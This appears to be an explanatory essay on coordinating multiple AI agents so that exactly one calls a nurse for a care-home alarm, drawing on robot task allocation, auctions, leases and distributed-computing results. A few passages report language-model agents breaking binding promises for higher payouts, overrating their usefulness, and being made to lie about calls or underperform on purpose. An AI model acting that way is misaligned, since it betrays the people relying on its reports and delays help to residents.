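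Suppose each of n agents picks a moment at random within a period of W seconds, and a call takes d seconds to become visible to the others. There is only one call if the two earliest moments are more than d seconds apart, which has probability

(1 − d/W)^n

The first call comes after W/(n + 1) seconds on average. The table shows the results for ten agents, assuming a call takes half a second to become visible.

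| Waiting period | Exactly one call | Average time to first call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60% | 0.9 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 85% | 2.7 seconds |
| 1 minute | 92% | 5.5 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 98% | 27 seconds |

A longer period reduces duplicates but delays help. A period of 30 seconds or a minute seems reasonable, because the resident waits only a few extra seconds on average and more than two calls are rare. Larger groups need longer periods. With twenty agents and a 30-second period, the chance of exactly one call falls from 85% to 71%. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reports a similar decline in a simulated race between agents that act at random, where the chance of a single winner was 81.5% with two agents and 19.3% with ten.

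This remedy tolerates disagreement about who is present better than the other three, because no agent needs a list. If some agents have left, the rest still call at their own times. If unexpected agents have joined, the only harm is a higher chance of duplicate calls. The agents do need a shared view of whether anyone has called. If five of them watch one log and five watch another, each group will make its own call. If none of them can see the others' calls, the nurse will get all ten.

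The waiting times must also be independent. Copies of a language model asked to "pick a random number of seconds" may all pick the same number and call at the same time. Each agent should instead get its waiting time from a random number generator, with a different seed for each agent.

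## How do groups of robots decide which of them takes a task?

Robots on a team can usually exchange messages, and they differ in location, equipment and remaining power. Designers therefore have more ways to assign tasks than they would with identical agents that cannot communicate. Engineers call the problem multi-robot task allocation. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) classify its many versions by whether each robot can do only one task at a time or some can do several, whether every task needs exactly one robot or some need more, and whether the team assigns only the tasks it has now or can also plan for later ones. They expect the scheme to suit software agents equally well.

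The care-home alarm needs one robot now, which makes it the easiest kind of task to allocate. An AI agent may be able to do several things at once, but that makes no difference when there is only one alarm. Choosing which robots should lift a tree together is much harder, because ten robots can form 1,023 different groups, and a group's value need not be the sum of its members' values. Planning ahead is also hard, because the team has to compare whole schedules. Both problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

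The scheme assumes that tasks are independent. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* covers tasks that affect one another, as when an agent phoning the nurse blocks the line another agent needs.

Gerkey and Matarić compare robots by having each one estimate its utility for a task. This is the expected quality of the result minus the expected cost, or zero if the robot can't do the task or the cost would exceed the quality. In the alarm example, an agent that has to phone has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, one that can text has 9.5, and one with no connection has 0. For a single alarm, the agent with the highest utility is chosen to help. It is still difficult to get the estimates to whoever makes the choice and to make sure they are right.

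### When the best robot for a task should do something else

With two tasks, giving each to the robot that does it best can be a mistake. Suppose two robots have these utilities, and each can do only one task.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 10 | 9 |
| **Robot 2** | 9 | 1 |

The greedy method picks the robot-task pair with the highest value, then the best pair that remains, and so on. In one example, it gives task A to robot 1 for a value of 10, which leaves task B to robot 2 for a value of 1, a total of 11. The best assignment gives task A to robot 2 and task B to robot 1, for a total of 18.

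The greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Each pair it picks can rule out at most two pairs of the best assignment, one that uses the same robot and one that uses the same task. Neither can be worth more than the pair it picked, because both were still available. So the best total is at most twice the greedy total. The loss can be nearly half. If both 9s in the table were 9.9 and the 1 were 0, the greedy total would be 10 and the best total 19.8.

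Computing the best assignment takes little time. Gerkey and Matarić ran a standard procedure, the Hungarian method, on a 700-megahertz computer that was modest even at the time. The method solved problems with tens of robots and tasks in under a millisecond, and problems with 300 robots in under a second. They also report anecdotal evidence that the greedy method does extremely well on typical robot problems, which rarely resemble the worst case.

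Emergencies seldom arrive together, though. Gerkey and Matarić say that when tasks arrive one at a time and a robot can't switch once it has started, the greedy method guarantees at least a third of the best total, and no rule can guarantee more without a forecast of later tasks. That guarantee can't hold for arbitrary utilities. Suppose task A arrives first and is worth 2 to robot 1 and 1 to robot 2. Robot 1 takes it, and then task B arrives, worth 100 to robot 1 and nothing to robot 2. The total is 2, but it would have been 101 if robot 2 had taken A and robot 1 had taken B. The proof they cite, by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs, is for utilities that behave like distances between points, which rules out such extremes.

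In the care home, one agent might be the only one able to unlock the front door for an ambulance. If phoning the nurse would tie that agent up, another agent should make the call, even if it would do so slightly less well.

### Announcing a task and collecting bids

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to hand out work by negotiating. A computer with a task to give out becomes the manager of that task and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Idle, eligible computers compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one they rank highest. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which does the work and reports the result.

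For the alarm, the care home's system would be the manager. It would announce that a resident needs the nurse, and each of the ten agents would bid its utility. The system would pick the agent that can text. If all ten bids were equal, it could pick any of them, so the method also works for symmetric agents, as long as the manager is not one of them.

In Smith's protocol, the manager can award the contract before the deadline, as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. How long it should wait for a better bid depends on how much that bid would add. A text is worth half a unit more than a phone call. If the resident loses 1 unit for every minute without help, as in the earlier waiting game, waiting more than 30 seconds for the texting agent's bid would lose more than it could gain.

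A single award prevents duplicate calls only if there is a single manager. Under Smith's rule, the computer that generates a task announces it. If the alarm went directly to all ten agents and each announced it to the other nine, there would be 10 announcements, 90 bids and 10 awards, and the nurse might get ten calls. To avoid this, the agents would first have to agree on a manager, which is no easier than agreeing on a caller.

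A task can be neglected when no computer bids for it. Smith distinguishes several causes because they need different responses. A manager that gets no bids can ask every computer to reply immediately and say whether it is busy, is ineligible or ranks the task too low. If all are busy or rank the task too low, the manager can wait and announce it again. If none is eligible, the manager can relax the conditions. It can also do the task itself, which would be the sensible last resort in the care home if its system can dial a phone.

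An award doesn't guarantee prompt help either. Bids are binding in Smith's design, and a computer can have several outstanding at once, so it may win several contracts and have to queue them. The version Smith built worked through the queue in order, and he recognised that an urgent task could wait behind trivial ones. Letting computers refuse an award would avoid this but would add at least one message to each contract. For the alarm, the extra message seems well worth sending. If the chosen computer breaks down, its manager can detect this and announce the task again.

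Smith tested the protocol on a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. He regarded his choices about the negotiation as tentative. The simulation shows that the protocol can assign work sensibly, but not how often it leaves a task undone.

### Auctions for several tasks

Some auctions can find the best assignment without any one machine collecting all the utilities. Each task has a price, and each robot chooses the task with the highest utility to it minus the price. When two robots choose the same task, its price goes up.

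In the example with two robots, both prices start at zero and both robots want task A. Robot 1 would make a profit of 10 on A and 9 on B, and robot 2 would make 9 on A and 1 on B. Once the price of A rises past 1, robot 1 does better to switch to B. Robot 2 still makes nearly 8 on A, so it stays, which gives the assignment worth 18. Robot 2 wins task A, although robot 1 is better at it, because only robot 1 has a good alternative.

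With only one task, no robot has another to choose, so the auction just finds the robot with the highest utility. The care home would need prices only if several residents needed help at once.

Robots that are far apart may be able to communicate only with their neighbours. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two auctions for fleets of vehicles in this position. In the simpler one, each vehicle takes at most one task. It bids on the task it values most among those where it can beat the highest bid it knows of. It then sends its neighbours a list of the highest bids it has seen and which vehicles made them, and they update their own lists. A vehicle that finds it has been outbid gives up the task and bids on another.

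In the second version, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a vehicle can take several tasks. It builds its list one task at a time, choosing whichever task most increases the list's total value. If another vehicle outbids it for a task, it drops that task and every task it added later, because it calculated the later tasks' value assuming it would also do the earlier one.

If the two robots from the example used the simpler version, robot 1 would win task A with a bid of 10. Robot 2 would lose with a bid of 9 and take task B instead. The total would be 11, the same as with the greedy method. If robot 1 could do both tasks at full value, the bundle algorithm would give it both, for a total of 19.

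Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about how vehicles score tasks, both auctions end with no task assigned to two vehicles and a total score no lower than a known bound. The auctions avoid assigning a task twice even when the vehicles have inconsistent information about their surroundings, because the vehicles need to agree only on who bid highest, not on the facts behind the bid. In numerical experiments, the auctions converged better and performed better than existing ones.

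The guarantee against duplicates applies only once the bids have spread through the whole network. Before that, several vehicles may each record themselves as the winner. Suppose the ten agents in the care home formed a ring and could message only their two neighbours. The highest bid would take five rounds of messages to reach the agent on the far side. If every agent called the nurse as soon as its own bid was the highest it had seen, all ten would call in the first round. An agent can't take back a phone call, whereas a vehicle that sets off early can turn back, as ships do when the rescue service requisitions another.

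### Acting when the need grows

Ants divide work without an auction. In a model from biology, a neglected task gives off a growing stimulus, such as the smell of untended brood. An ant starts the task when the stimulus passes its own threshold, or becomes more likely to start as the stimulus grows. Ants with low thresholds start first, and if they reduce the stimulus enough, the others may never join in.

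Krieger and Billeter (2000), in *The call of duty*, tested this on teams of up to 12 real robots that had to maintain their nest's energy store by fetching "food". Each robot left the nest when the stored energy fell below its own threshold. In teams of three, six and nine, the energy stayed stable and well above the lowest threshold, so some robots were always in reserve. In teams of 12, it declined steadily but never ran out. The thresholds had to differ because, as Krieger and Billeter point out, robots with the same threshold and the same stimulus all switch at once, which usually regulates the work poorly.

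Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg note in *Self-Organised Task Allocation in a Group of Robots* that each foraging robot tends to retrieve less as the group grows, and they propose another rule inspired by biology for adjusting how many robots go out. But success at foraging doesn't show that thresholds can limit a task to one helper, because a second forager usually brings back something useful, while a second call to the nurse only wastes effort.

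For the alarm, the stimulus could be how long it has gone unanswered. If the first agent's threshold is 5 seconds, the second's 10 and so on, the first agent calls after 5 seconds, and the second calls only if nobody has dealt with the alarm after 10. Each agent therefore has a standby duty that starts at a definite time.

Identical agents can use a version with chance in it. In a common form of the model, an agent that meets a stimulus of strength s and has threshold θ acts with probability

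s² / (s² + θ²)

Suppose each of the ten agents makes an independent draw every second, s is the number of seconds since the alarm and θ is 60. Each agent has a 0.03% chance of calling on the draw at one second and a 2.7% chance on the draw at ten seconds. If every agent sees a call before the next draw, the first call comes after 9 seconds on average, and in 89% of alarms the nurse gets exactly one call. A single agent using the same rule would take about 20 seconds on average. Unlike acting with probability 1/n, this rule doesn't require the agents to know how many of them there are. If few are present, the need grows until one of them acts.

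The stimulus has to drop as soon as an agent starts to help. Suppose the alarm stays on until the nurse arrives, and the agents can't see one another's calls. Then the stimulus keeps rising after the first call, and more agents call. With the staggered thresholds, the nurse would get all ten calls if she took more than 50 seconds to reach the resident. The care home could prevent this by marking the alarm as "being handled" once a call begins, but the mark would also keep the agents from calling if that first call failed.

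According to *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi-robot systems*, methods that use only local sensing are robust and easy to extend to large groups, but hard to design because there are few formal tools for analysing them. The alarm example is simple enough to calculate, unlike a home with many kinds of alarm, each with its own stimulus.

### Impatience and giving up

*ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) describes a system for robots that may break down without being able to report it. For each task, a robot has a number called its motivation, which starts at zero and rises over time. The robot starts the task when this number passes a threshold. The number rises at a rate called the robot's "impatience", which is high when no robot is working on the task and lower when a teammate has announced that it is working on it.

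At each step, the robot computes

new motivation = (old motivation + impatience) × a × b × c × d

Each of the four factors is normally 1, and the motivation returns to zero if any of them is 0. Factor a is 0 when the robot's sensors indicate that the task doesn't need doing, and b is 0 while the robot is busy with another task. Factor c is 0 at the moment the robot first hears that a particular teammate has started the task. Factor d is 0 when the robot has given up the task, which it does after working on it for a set time if a teammate has taken over, or after another set time even if nobody has.

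Suppose each of ten agents calls the nurse when its motivation reaches 30. One agent's motivation rises by 6 a second and the other nine's by 3. The first agent calls after 5 seconds and announces it, which resets the others' motivation to zero and slows its rise to 1 a second. If the nurse responds within the next 30 seconds, the nine never call. If the first agent has dialled a dead number, they reach 30 again 35 seconds after the alarm, even if the first agent is still announcing that it is on the phone. But the nine all call at once because their rates are the same, so each agent needs a different slow rate as well as a different fast one.

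Parker tested the system on three small robots, GREEN, BLUE and GOLD, that had to find two simulated spills of hazardous waste, move them, and report their progress from time to time. GREEN began by looking for the spills while the others waited. When the experimenters got in its way, BLUE eventually took over the search and GREEN stopped searching. In another run, the experimenters removed BLUE while it was moving one of the spills. GOLD, which had been making all the progress reports, took over that job, so GREEN and GOLD then had to interrupt their work to report. Parker describes only typical runs, which show that the robots could recover from such failures but not how reliably they did.

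Parker also proved that a team finishes its whole mission unless a robot fails, provided that each task can be done by at least one robot and that a working robot always makes some progress if it spends long enough on a task. If robots do fail, the only tasks left undone are ones they were designed to do or that depended on those robots. The proof assumes that robots never add to the work that remains. In *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, Parker likewise excludes missions in which doing one task undoes another. The proof doesn't rule out extra calls to the nurse, which do harm even though they don't undo the first call.

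Parker criticised negotiation schemes like the contract net for paying too little attention to what happens after a task has been assigned. ALLIANCE is less efficient because nobody divides the work in advance, but more robust because every robot keeps checking whether the work is getting done. Parker thought combining the two approaches might give the benefits of both. The care home could do this by having its system award the call to one agent while the other nine let their impatience rise slowly.

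The table shows how many messages each method needs for one alarm and ten agents. A broadcast counts as one message, as in Gerkey and Matarić's comparison.

| Method | Messages before the call | Messages during the call |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent broadcasts its utility | 10 | None |
| Contract net, run by the home's system | 12 | 1 report at the end |
| Consensus auction, with the agents in a ring | 50 | None |
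| Response thresholds | None | None, if the agents can see the call |
| ALLIANCE | None | 1 at each regular interval |

A modern network could easily handle any of these numbers. Delay matters more, and the methods without an auction are not always faster. Agents using thresholds or impatience deliberately wait several seconds so that one of them can go first, while software could complete a round of bidding in much less than a second. Auctions are at a disadvantage when messages are slow or no working manager is available.

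### Language models as managers and bidders

In several experiments from 2026, described earlier, language models divided work in ways that resemble these methods. Yuan and colleagues gave pairs of agents a procedure in which they first decide whether a target needs one agent or more, which is one of Gerkey and Matarić's questions. The pairs almost always succeeded, so a capable model can classify simple tasks well enough for a fixed rule to assign them.

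Managers did worse when the task was complicated. In the study by Shen and colleagues, for example, ethical constraints got lost between manager and team. Important details can also get lost in the short task description of a contract-net announcement. If the care home announces the task as "dial the nurse's number", an agent that reaches voicemail has done what it was asked. The agent would have a reason to try again if the task were "make sure the nurse knows that this resident needs help".

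A binding bid is also less reliable when a language model makes it. Smith's computers were programmed to honour their bids. Most of the models that Shi and colleagues tested broke promises when doing so raised their own payout, at least when told to maximise it. A safer design would have the model decide whether to bid and ordinary software place the call as soon as the model is awarded the task.

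Models can also misjudge how much they are needed, like the overeager teachers in the experiment by Teo and colleagues. Such a model might bid on every task and overrate its own help. None of these experiments included an auction, so they suggest where one might go wrong but do not measure how often it would.

### Bids from agents with different owners

All these methods were designed for machines on the same side. Parker explicitly assumes that robots do not lie or try to defeat one another. The ten agents in the care home have ten owners, who may want their agents to avoid the work or get credit for it.

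Even when every bid is honest, picking the highest one favours agents that are bad at judging themselves. Suppose nine agents are worth 9 units each and estimate this correctly. The tenth is worth only 5, but its estimates are noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 units. It will rate itself above 9 about 16% of the time, and each time it will win the award and the home will lose 4 units. An error that all ten share does less damage to the choice, because it leaves their order unchanged. But if all ten wrongly believe that they can reach the nurse, the award will go to an agent that can't, and re-announcing the task won't help.

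An owner who wants to avoid the work can have their agent understate its fitness or report that it is busy, which amounts to holding back in the volunteer's dilemma. If all ten agents report that they are busy, none of them bids. This could happen without any lying, because each computer in the contract net ranks tasks for itself. Smith warned against relying on a single priority number because that would assume everyone agrees on which tasks are important. Each of the ten agents could rank its owner's business above a stranger's alarm.

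False claims to be helping can also do harm. In ALLIANCE, a false announcement holds the other robots back only for a limited time, and the same robot can't reset their motivation twice. Parker added that limit to cope with a teammate that fails persistently, but it also limits the damage from a liar. With the rates used above, an honest agent would call 10 seconds after the alarm if it heard nothing. Its nine teammates could still delay it by another 270 seconds if each falsely announced a call just before it would have acted.

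Payment can give agents a reason to bid honestly. Suppose the care home asks each agent how much it would need to be paid to contact the nurse, picks the lowest bidder, and pays it the second-lowest bid. This is a version of the second-price auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. The agent that can text has a cost of 0.5, and the others, which have to phone, have a cost of 1. If all are honest, the texting agent wins, receives 1 and gains 0.5. Asking for less wouldn't change what it receives, and asking for more than 1 would lose it the job. An agent that has to phone could win by asking for 0.4, but it would then receive 0.5 for work that costs it 1.

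In a first-price auction, the winner receives what it asked for, so the texting agent would do better to ask for almost 1. Some of the robot systems that Gerkey and Matarić reviewed use first-price auctions. These work because the designers programmed the robots to bid their true values.

The second-price rule gives agents a reason to report their costs truthfully, but not their abilities. Suppose one agent has a cost of 0.5 but reaches the nurse only half the time, and another has a cost of 1 and always reaches her. The expected total is 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5 with the first agent and 10 − 1 = 9 with the second, but the auction picks the first. Owners could also collude, for instance by having nine agents ask for 8 units so that the tenth receives 8.

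Payment may also influence some models much more than others. In Malenfant's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol checked for danger almost exactly when checking paid, while Claude Fable 5 often checked at a loss. Some auctions rely on bidders to pursue their own gain, and that assumption would probably predict Sol's bids better than Fable 5's.

The care home could instead judge the agents by their past performance. In L-ALLIANCE, an extension of ALLIANCE, each robot times its teammates at work, so it doesn't need them to report their own abilities. It predicts how long each will take by adding one standard deviation to the average of that teammate's recent attempts. The home's system could similarly record how often and how quickly each agent had reached the nurse, and weight that agent's bids accordingly. A new agent would have no record, and the home might need many alarms to tell a good agent from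 a lucky one. An owner who wanted to avoid the work could also let their agent perform badly until the home stopped choosing it, so a poor record would have to carry a penalty for the owner, such as a fee paid towards the agents that answer in its place.

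## What if the agent that took the task goes silent?

Even if the right agent takes the alarm, it still has to make the call. If agent 1 claims the alarm and then crashes, the other nine may keep holding back, leaving the resident without help.

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a mid-1990s simulation in which a company of attack helicopters stopped at a holding point while a single scout flew ahead to inspect the battle position. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

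A crashed agent can look exactly like a slow one. *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency* (2016) uses a common model of a computer network in which each process runs at its own speed, unknown to the rest, and messages always arrive but may take any length of time. In such a network, even after an hour of silence from agent 1, the other agents can't tell whether it has crashed. If agent 1 crashes while broadcasting its claim to the task, the message may also reach only some of the others, so agents 2 to 5 may be waiting for agent 1 while agents 6 to 10 don't know about the claim.

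### The two generals

Asking agent 1 whether it is still working helps only if both the question and the answer get through. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a well-known puzzle about this problem. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

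General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A can't be sure the message arrived, so General B sends back an acknowledgement. But B can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on.

No number of messages is enough for the generals to attack together. If none arrives, B doesn't know about the plan, so they can't. Suppose k messages are too few but k + 1 would be enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message goes missing. But then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

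Halpern and Moses prove more generally that messages can't create common knowledge when delivery isn't guaranteed. Each message that arrives adds at most one layer of "A knows that B knows", and a guaranteed joint attack requires every layer.

The alarm problem is easier, because one agent can succeed alone. But similar reasoning shows that the agents can't hand over the job without risking two calls or none. Suppose agent 1 calls if no messages arrive, and a procedure sometimes passes the job to agent 2 but always produces exactly one call. Take a case in which agent 2 calls, and imagine that the last message to arrive had been lost. Its sender would notice no difference and would act as before. The other agent would then have to act as before too, or there would be two calls or none. Removing the messages one by one leads to a case in which no messages arrive and agent 2 still calls, which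 contradicts the assumption that agent 1 would.

Repeating messages makes such failures rare. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three copies is one in a million. But the chance never reaches zero, so the care home has to decide which mistake it would rather risk.

### At least once or at most once

Under an at-least-once rule, agents keep trying until they have confirmation that someone has done the task. If agent 1 claims the alarm and goes silent, agent 2 therefore calls, and the call may be made twice. An at-most-once rule forbids agents to repeat a task that another may already have done, so agent 2 holds back and the call may never be made.

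With the values assumed for the alarm, a call from agent 2 gains 9 units if agent 1 never got through and loses 1 if it did. Agent 2 should therefore call whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that agent 1 failed. An at-most-once rule makes more sense when repetition is dangerous, as with an insulin injection.

In *At-Most-Once Semantics in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, Kentros, Kiayias and colleagues (2009) proved a strict limit on at-most-once rules for agents that run at unpredictable speeds. If there are n jobs and f agents may crash, no method can guarantee that more than n − f jobs get done. Roughly, this is because each of the f agents might crash just as it is about to do a job. The other agents can't tell whether the job was done, so none of them may attempt it. With 100 injections to give and three possible crashes, no method can guarantee more than 97. With one alarm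 to raise and one possible crash, no method can guarantee that the alarm gets raised.

This is a worst case, since an agent may also crash between jobs and leave no doubt about which jobs were done. Kentros and colleagues found methods that reach the limit for two agents, and a method for larger groups that comes reasonably close when there are many jobs.

The corresponding question for at-least-once rules is how much work it takes to finish everything. Computer scientists call this the Do-All problem. A group of p processors must complete t independent tasks, provided that at least one processor survives. Chlebus, Gąsieniec and colleagues (2014) point out in *Doing-it-All with Bounded Work and Communication* that the processors wouldn't need to communicate if each did every task, but the work would then be p × t. Ten agents with 100 alarms would make 1,000 calls. If each agent instead told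 the others whenever it finished a task, they would repeat much less work but send about one message for every call they saved.

Crashes make some extra work unavoidable. Earlier research had shown that without randomness, the total must grow at least as fast as

t + p log p / log log p

The first term is the work of doing each task once, and the second is the extra work that crashes can cause. This count includes steps that processors spend waiting. Chlebus and colleagues proved that a method exists whose work grows like t + p (log p)², though they did not give an efficient way to construct it. In both formulas the extra term depends on the number of agents, not tasks, so it matters little when tasks greatly outnumber agents. But when ten agents share a single alarm, the extra calls could easily outnumber the useful one.

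The agents also need to learn that the tasks are done. *Ordered and Delayed Adversaries and How to Work against Them* (2017) calls Do-All "completed" when all the tasks are done, and "solved" only when every working processor also knows their outcomes. If the nurse is already on her way, agents that haven't heard this will still be preparing to call her.

### A claim that expires

A claim is much safer if it has a time limit. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over something for a limited period. It proposes them for computers that keep copies of shared files. Before changing a file, the server needs the approval of every computer that holds a lease on it. If one of them doesn't answer, the server can go ahead once that lease runs out, without finding out whether the computer has failed or is only slow.

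In the care home, the home's own system could grant the leases. Here is how it might handle one alarm.

1. **Alarm.** The system sends all ten agents the incident number and the order in which they should act.
2. **Claim.** Agent 1 asks for the lease. The system deals with one request at a time and grants the lease only if nobody holds it, so two agents can't both get it. The lease will expire in 15 seconds.
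3. **Progress signal.** Agent 1 starts to call the nurse. Every 4 seconds it reports what stage it has reached, and each report extends the lease to 15 seconds from that moment.
4. **Expiry.** Agent 1 crashes just after its second report, 8 seconds in. No more reports arrive, and the lease runs out at 23 seconds.
5. **Next in line.** The system gives the lease to agent 2, which checks whether the nurse already knows and, if not, calls her.
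6. **Announcement.** The nurse confirms that she is on her way. Agent 2 records this, and the system informs all the agents. Only now are the agents on standby released.

The expiry fills a gap in California's reporting rule, which requires people to step in if they know the chosen reporter has failed but doesn't require them to check.

A progress signal should show that the task is advancing, not just that the program is running. Otherwise an agent waiting on a dead connection could renew its lease forever. The system could refuse to renew the lease if the agent reports the same stage for too long, much as Parker's robots give up a task after a set time.

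If agent 2 also fails, going through the rest of the list may be a mistake. The phone line may be down, or all ten agents may be copies of one model with the same fault, and ten leases of 15 seconds would take two and a half minutes to run out. After the second failure, the system would do better to escalate by another route, such as sounding a bell in the staff room. The agents also need a fallback in case the system itself stops answering. Each could wait a different length of time and then call, at the risk of a duplicate call.

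An expired lease doesn't stop its former holder from acting. If agent 1 was only slow, it may resume and dial the nurse after agent 2 has taken over, so it should check its lease just before dialling and allow a margin. To calculate the time a holder can safely use, Gray and Cheriton start with the lease's length and subtract the time the grant takes to arrive and an allowance for differences between clocks. If the grant takes half a second to arrive and the allowance is one second, agent 1 should treat a 15-second lease as lasting 13.5 seconds. The agent could still freeze between checking and dialling. If all calls went through the home's own phone system, that system could reject calls from any agent whose lease had expired.

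### How long should the lease last?

A short lease limits how long the resident waits after a crash, but it also expires on agents that are merely slow. To see the trade-off, suppose at first that there are no progress signals. Agent 1 crashes immediately after claiming 5% of alarms. Otherwise it takes 20 seconds on average to reach the nurse, and the chance that it takes longer than L seconds is e^(−L/20). Agent 2 always works and calls as soon as the lease expires. The resident loses 1 unit for each minute of delay, and a duplicate call loses 1 unit. If we ignore the chance that agent 2 gets through before a slow agent 1, a lease of L seconds has an expected loss of

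0.05 × L/60 + 0.95 × e^(−L/20)

| Length of lease | Chance of a duplicate call | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 58% | 0.58 |
| 30 seconds | 21% | 0.24 |
| 80 seconds | 2% | 0.08 |
| 2 minutes | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 5 minutes | Almost 0% | 0.25 |

The best length is about 81 seconds. If the resident were in greater danger and lost 10 units a minute, the best length would be about 35 seconds.

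Progress signals improve this greatly, because the lease then has to outlast only a few missing signals instead of the whole call. With a signal every 4 seconds and a 15-second lease, a working agent loses the lease only if three signals in a row go missing. If each signal has a 5% chance of going missing, independently of the others, this happens in fewer than 0.2% of calls that last a minute. The expected loss falls below 0.02 units, and the resident never waits more than 15 seconds for a replacement. But signals may not fail independently. If agent 1 loses its connection to the system but not to the phone line, all its signals will go missing and the nurse will get two calls.

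Renewals also take some effort. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, computers with very short leases had to keep checking with the server. A 10-second lease cut this traffic to about a tenth of its level without leases, at least for files that only one computer used, and longer leases reduced it only a little more.

### Making a second call harmless

The care home could also make duplicates less harmful by using an idempotent action, which has the same effect done twice as done once. Phoning the nurse is not idempotent, because each call takes up her time. Turning on a pager alert for incident 4827 could be, if a second message with the same number changed nothing on the screen. Ten phone calls are worth 0 units in the example, but ten such messages would be worth 9, the same as one call. The agents would then have no reason to wait for a lease to run out, since waiting would only delay the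 resident's help.

Like the rule based on identifiers, this works only if each emergency has a single incident number. And some actions, such as a second injection of insulin, have lasting effects that an incident number can't undo.

Methods for the Do-All problem depend on idempotent tasks, which can be repeated without harm. *The Task Completion Problem and its Application to Crash-Resilient Computation* (Fischer and Gelles, 2026) considers a network in which any fixed fraction of the computers, short of all of them, may crash. Some may crash while reporting what they have done, which can leave the survivors with different lists of unfinished tasks. Agreeing on one list after every step could take a number of rounds proportional to the size of the network, so in Fischer and Gelles's method each computer works from its own list. A prearranged scheme makes several computers responsible for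 each task and spreads the load so that few have too much to do. A computer that missed a report may repeat a finished task, which is why the tasks must be idempotent.

Fischer and Gelles prove that this method finishes n tasks on n computers in a number of rounds proportional to log n, if each task takes one round, which is close to the fastest possible. However, they assume that a computer always completes its task unless it crashes. An agent in the care home might run without crashing and still fail because the nurse doesn't pick up. It should therefore report the task as done only after she confirms the message.

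### The duty to tell the team

A lease deals with an agent that can no longer communicate. An agent that is still running but can't reach the nurse should tell the others rather than let its lease run out, because this saves time.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions explains why teamwork requires this. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by obeying signs, but only drivers in a convoy are doing something together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) holds that team members must know and care how the whole effort is going.

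Suppose one driver is leading another who doesn't know the way home. The leader learns that the road ahead is closed, concludes that the trip is impossible and turns off the road without a word. If each driver had intended only to do their own part while it made sense, the leader would have done nothing wrong, even though the second driver is now lost.

The theory prevents this by defining a joint commitment with three conditions, which Tambe sets out. First, the members mutually believe that the goal has not yet been achieved. Second, they mutually know that they all want to achieve it. Third, until they mutually know that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, they mutually believe that each member is either still pursuing it or, having privately discovered that one of these is true, is committed to telling the rest.

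If the ten agents had such a commitment, an agent that found the nurse already in the resident's room would have to tell the other nine instead of just dropping the alarm. An agent that found the phone line dead would also have to tell them, since they might have another way to reach the nurse.

Halpern and Moses's result applies here too, because an agent can't be sure of creating mutual belief over an unreliable network. But the theory requires only that the agent commit to trying. A crashed agent can't try, so the duty to tell the team only complements a lease.

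Tambe built these ideas into a system called STEAM after years of failures like that of the crashed scout, whose silence left the other agents waiting. In another failure, a pilot agent destroyed an enemy vehicle but didn't tell the others, who planned an unnecessary detour around it.

In STEAM, a team can end a joint activity only by updating what its members mutually believe. An agent that privately learns the activity is over must therefore broadcast this, unless the others very likely know already. The system also records how the activity depends on each member's role. If a vital role is vacant, the agents look for a teammate that can fill it and has no equally vital job. The replacement announces the change and drops any conflicting minor tasks. For example, when the orders assigned no one to scout, another part of the company could take over the scouting. When the only scout crashed,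 the company could not replace it, but recognised this and flew home.

But the others can replace a member only if they notice that it has failed. The pilots could see that a helicopter had been destroyed. In simulated football, where Tambe also used STEAM, players often failed to recognise their teammates' failures. The care home is more like the football match, because a crashed program leaves nothing for the other agents to see.

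Telling everyone everything can overload a team, so a STEAM agent sends a message only if

(chance that the others don't know) × (loss if they don't) > cost of the message

Suppose agent 1 has reached the nurse, and there is a 50% chance that agent 2 doesn't know and will call her again, at a loss of 1 unit. Telling agent 2 then avoids an expected loss of half a unit, which is likely far more than the loss from sending a short message.

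Tambe compared three teams of four helicopters under six sets of conditions. The team that followed this rule completed its mission every time. A team that always communicated also succeeded, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The third team communicated only when the potential loss was high, and even under normal conditions it got stuck on the way to the battle position because one message was missing.

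### Claims in two coding projects

Developers have recently had teams of language models claim tasks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no manager and no way to message one another. To claim a task, an agent added a text file naming the task to a shared folder, and it removed the file when it finished. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that stored their shared code made the second choose another.

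This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single huge task. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so the extra agents didn't help. Claiming tasks prevents duplicate work only if agents can identify separate pieces of work in advance.

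Carlini solved the problem by dividing the work differently. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler compiled the rest, which were chosen at random. Agents with different selections then found different bugs. This wouldn't help with the alarm, which can't be divided.

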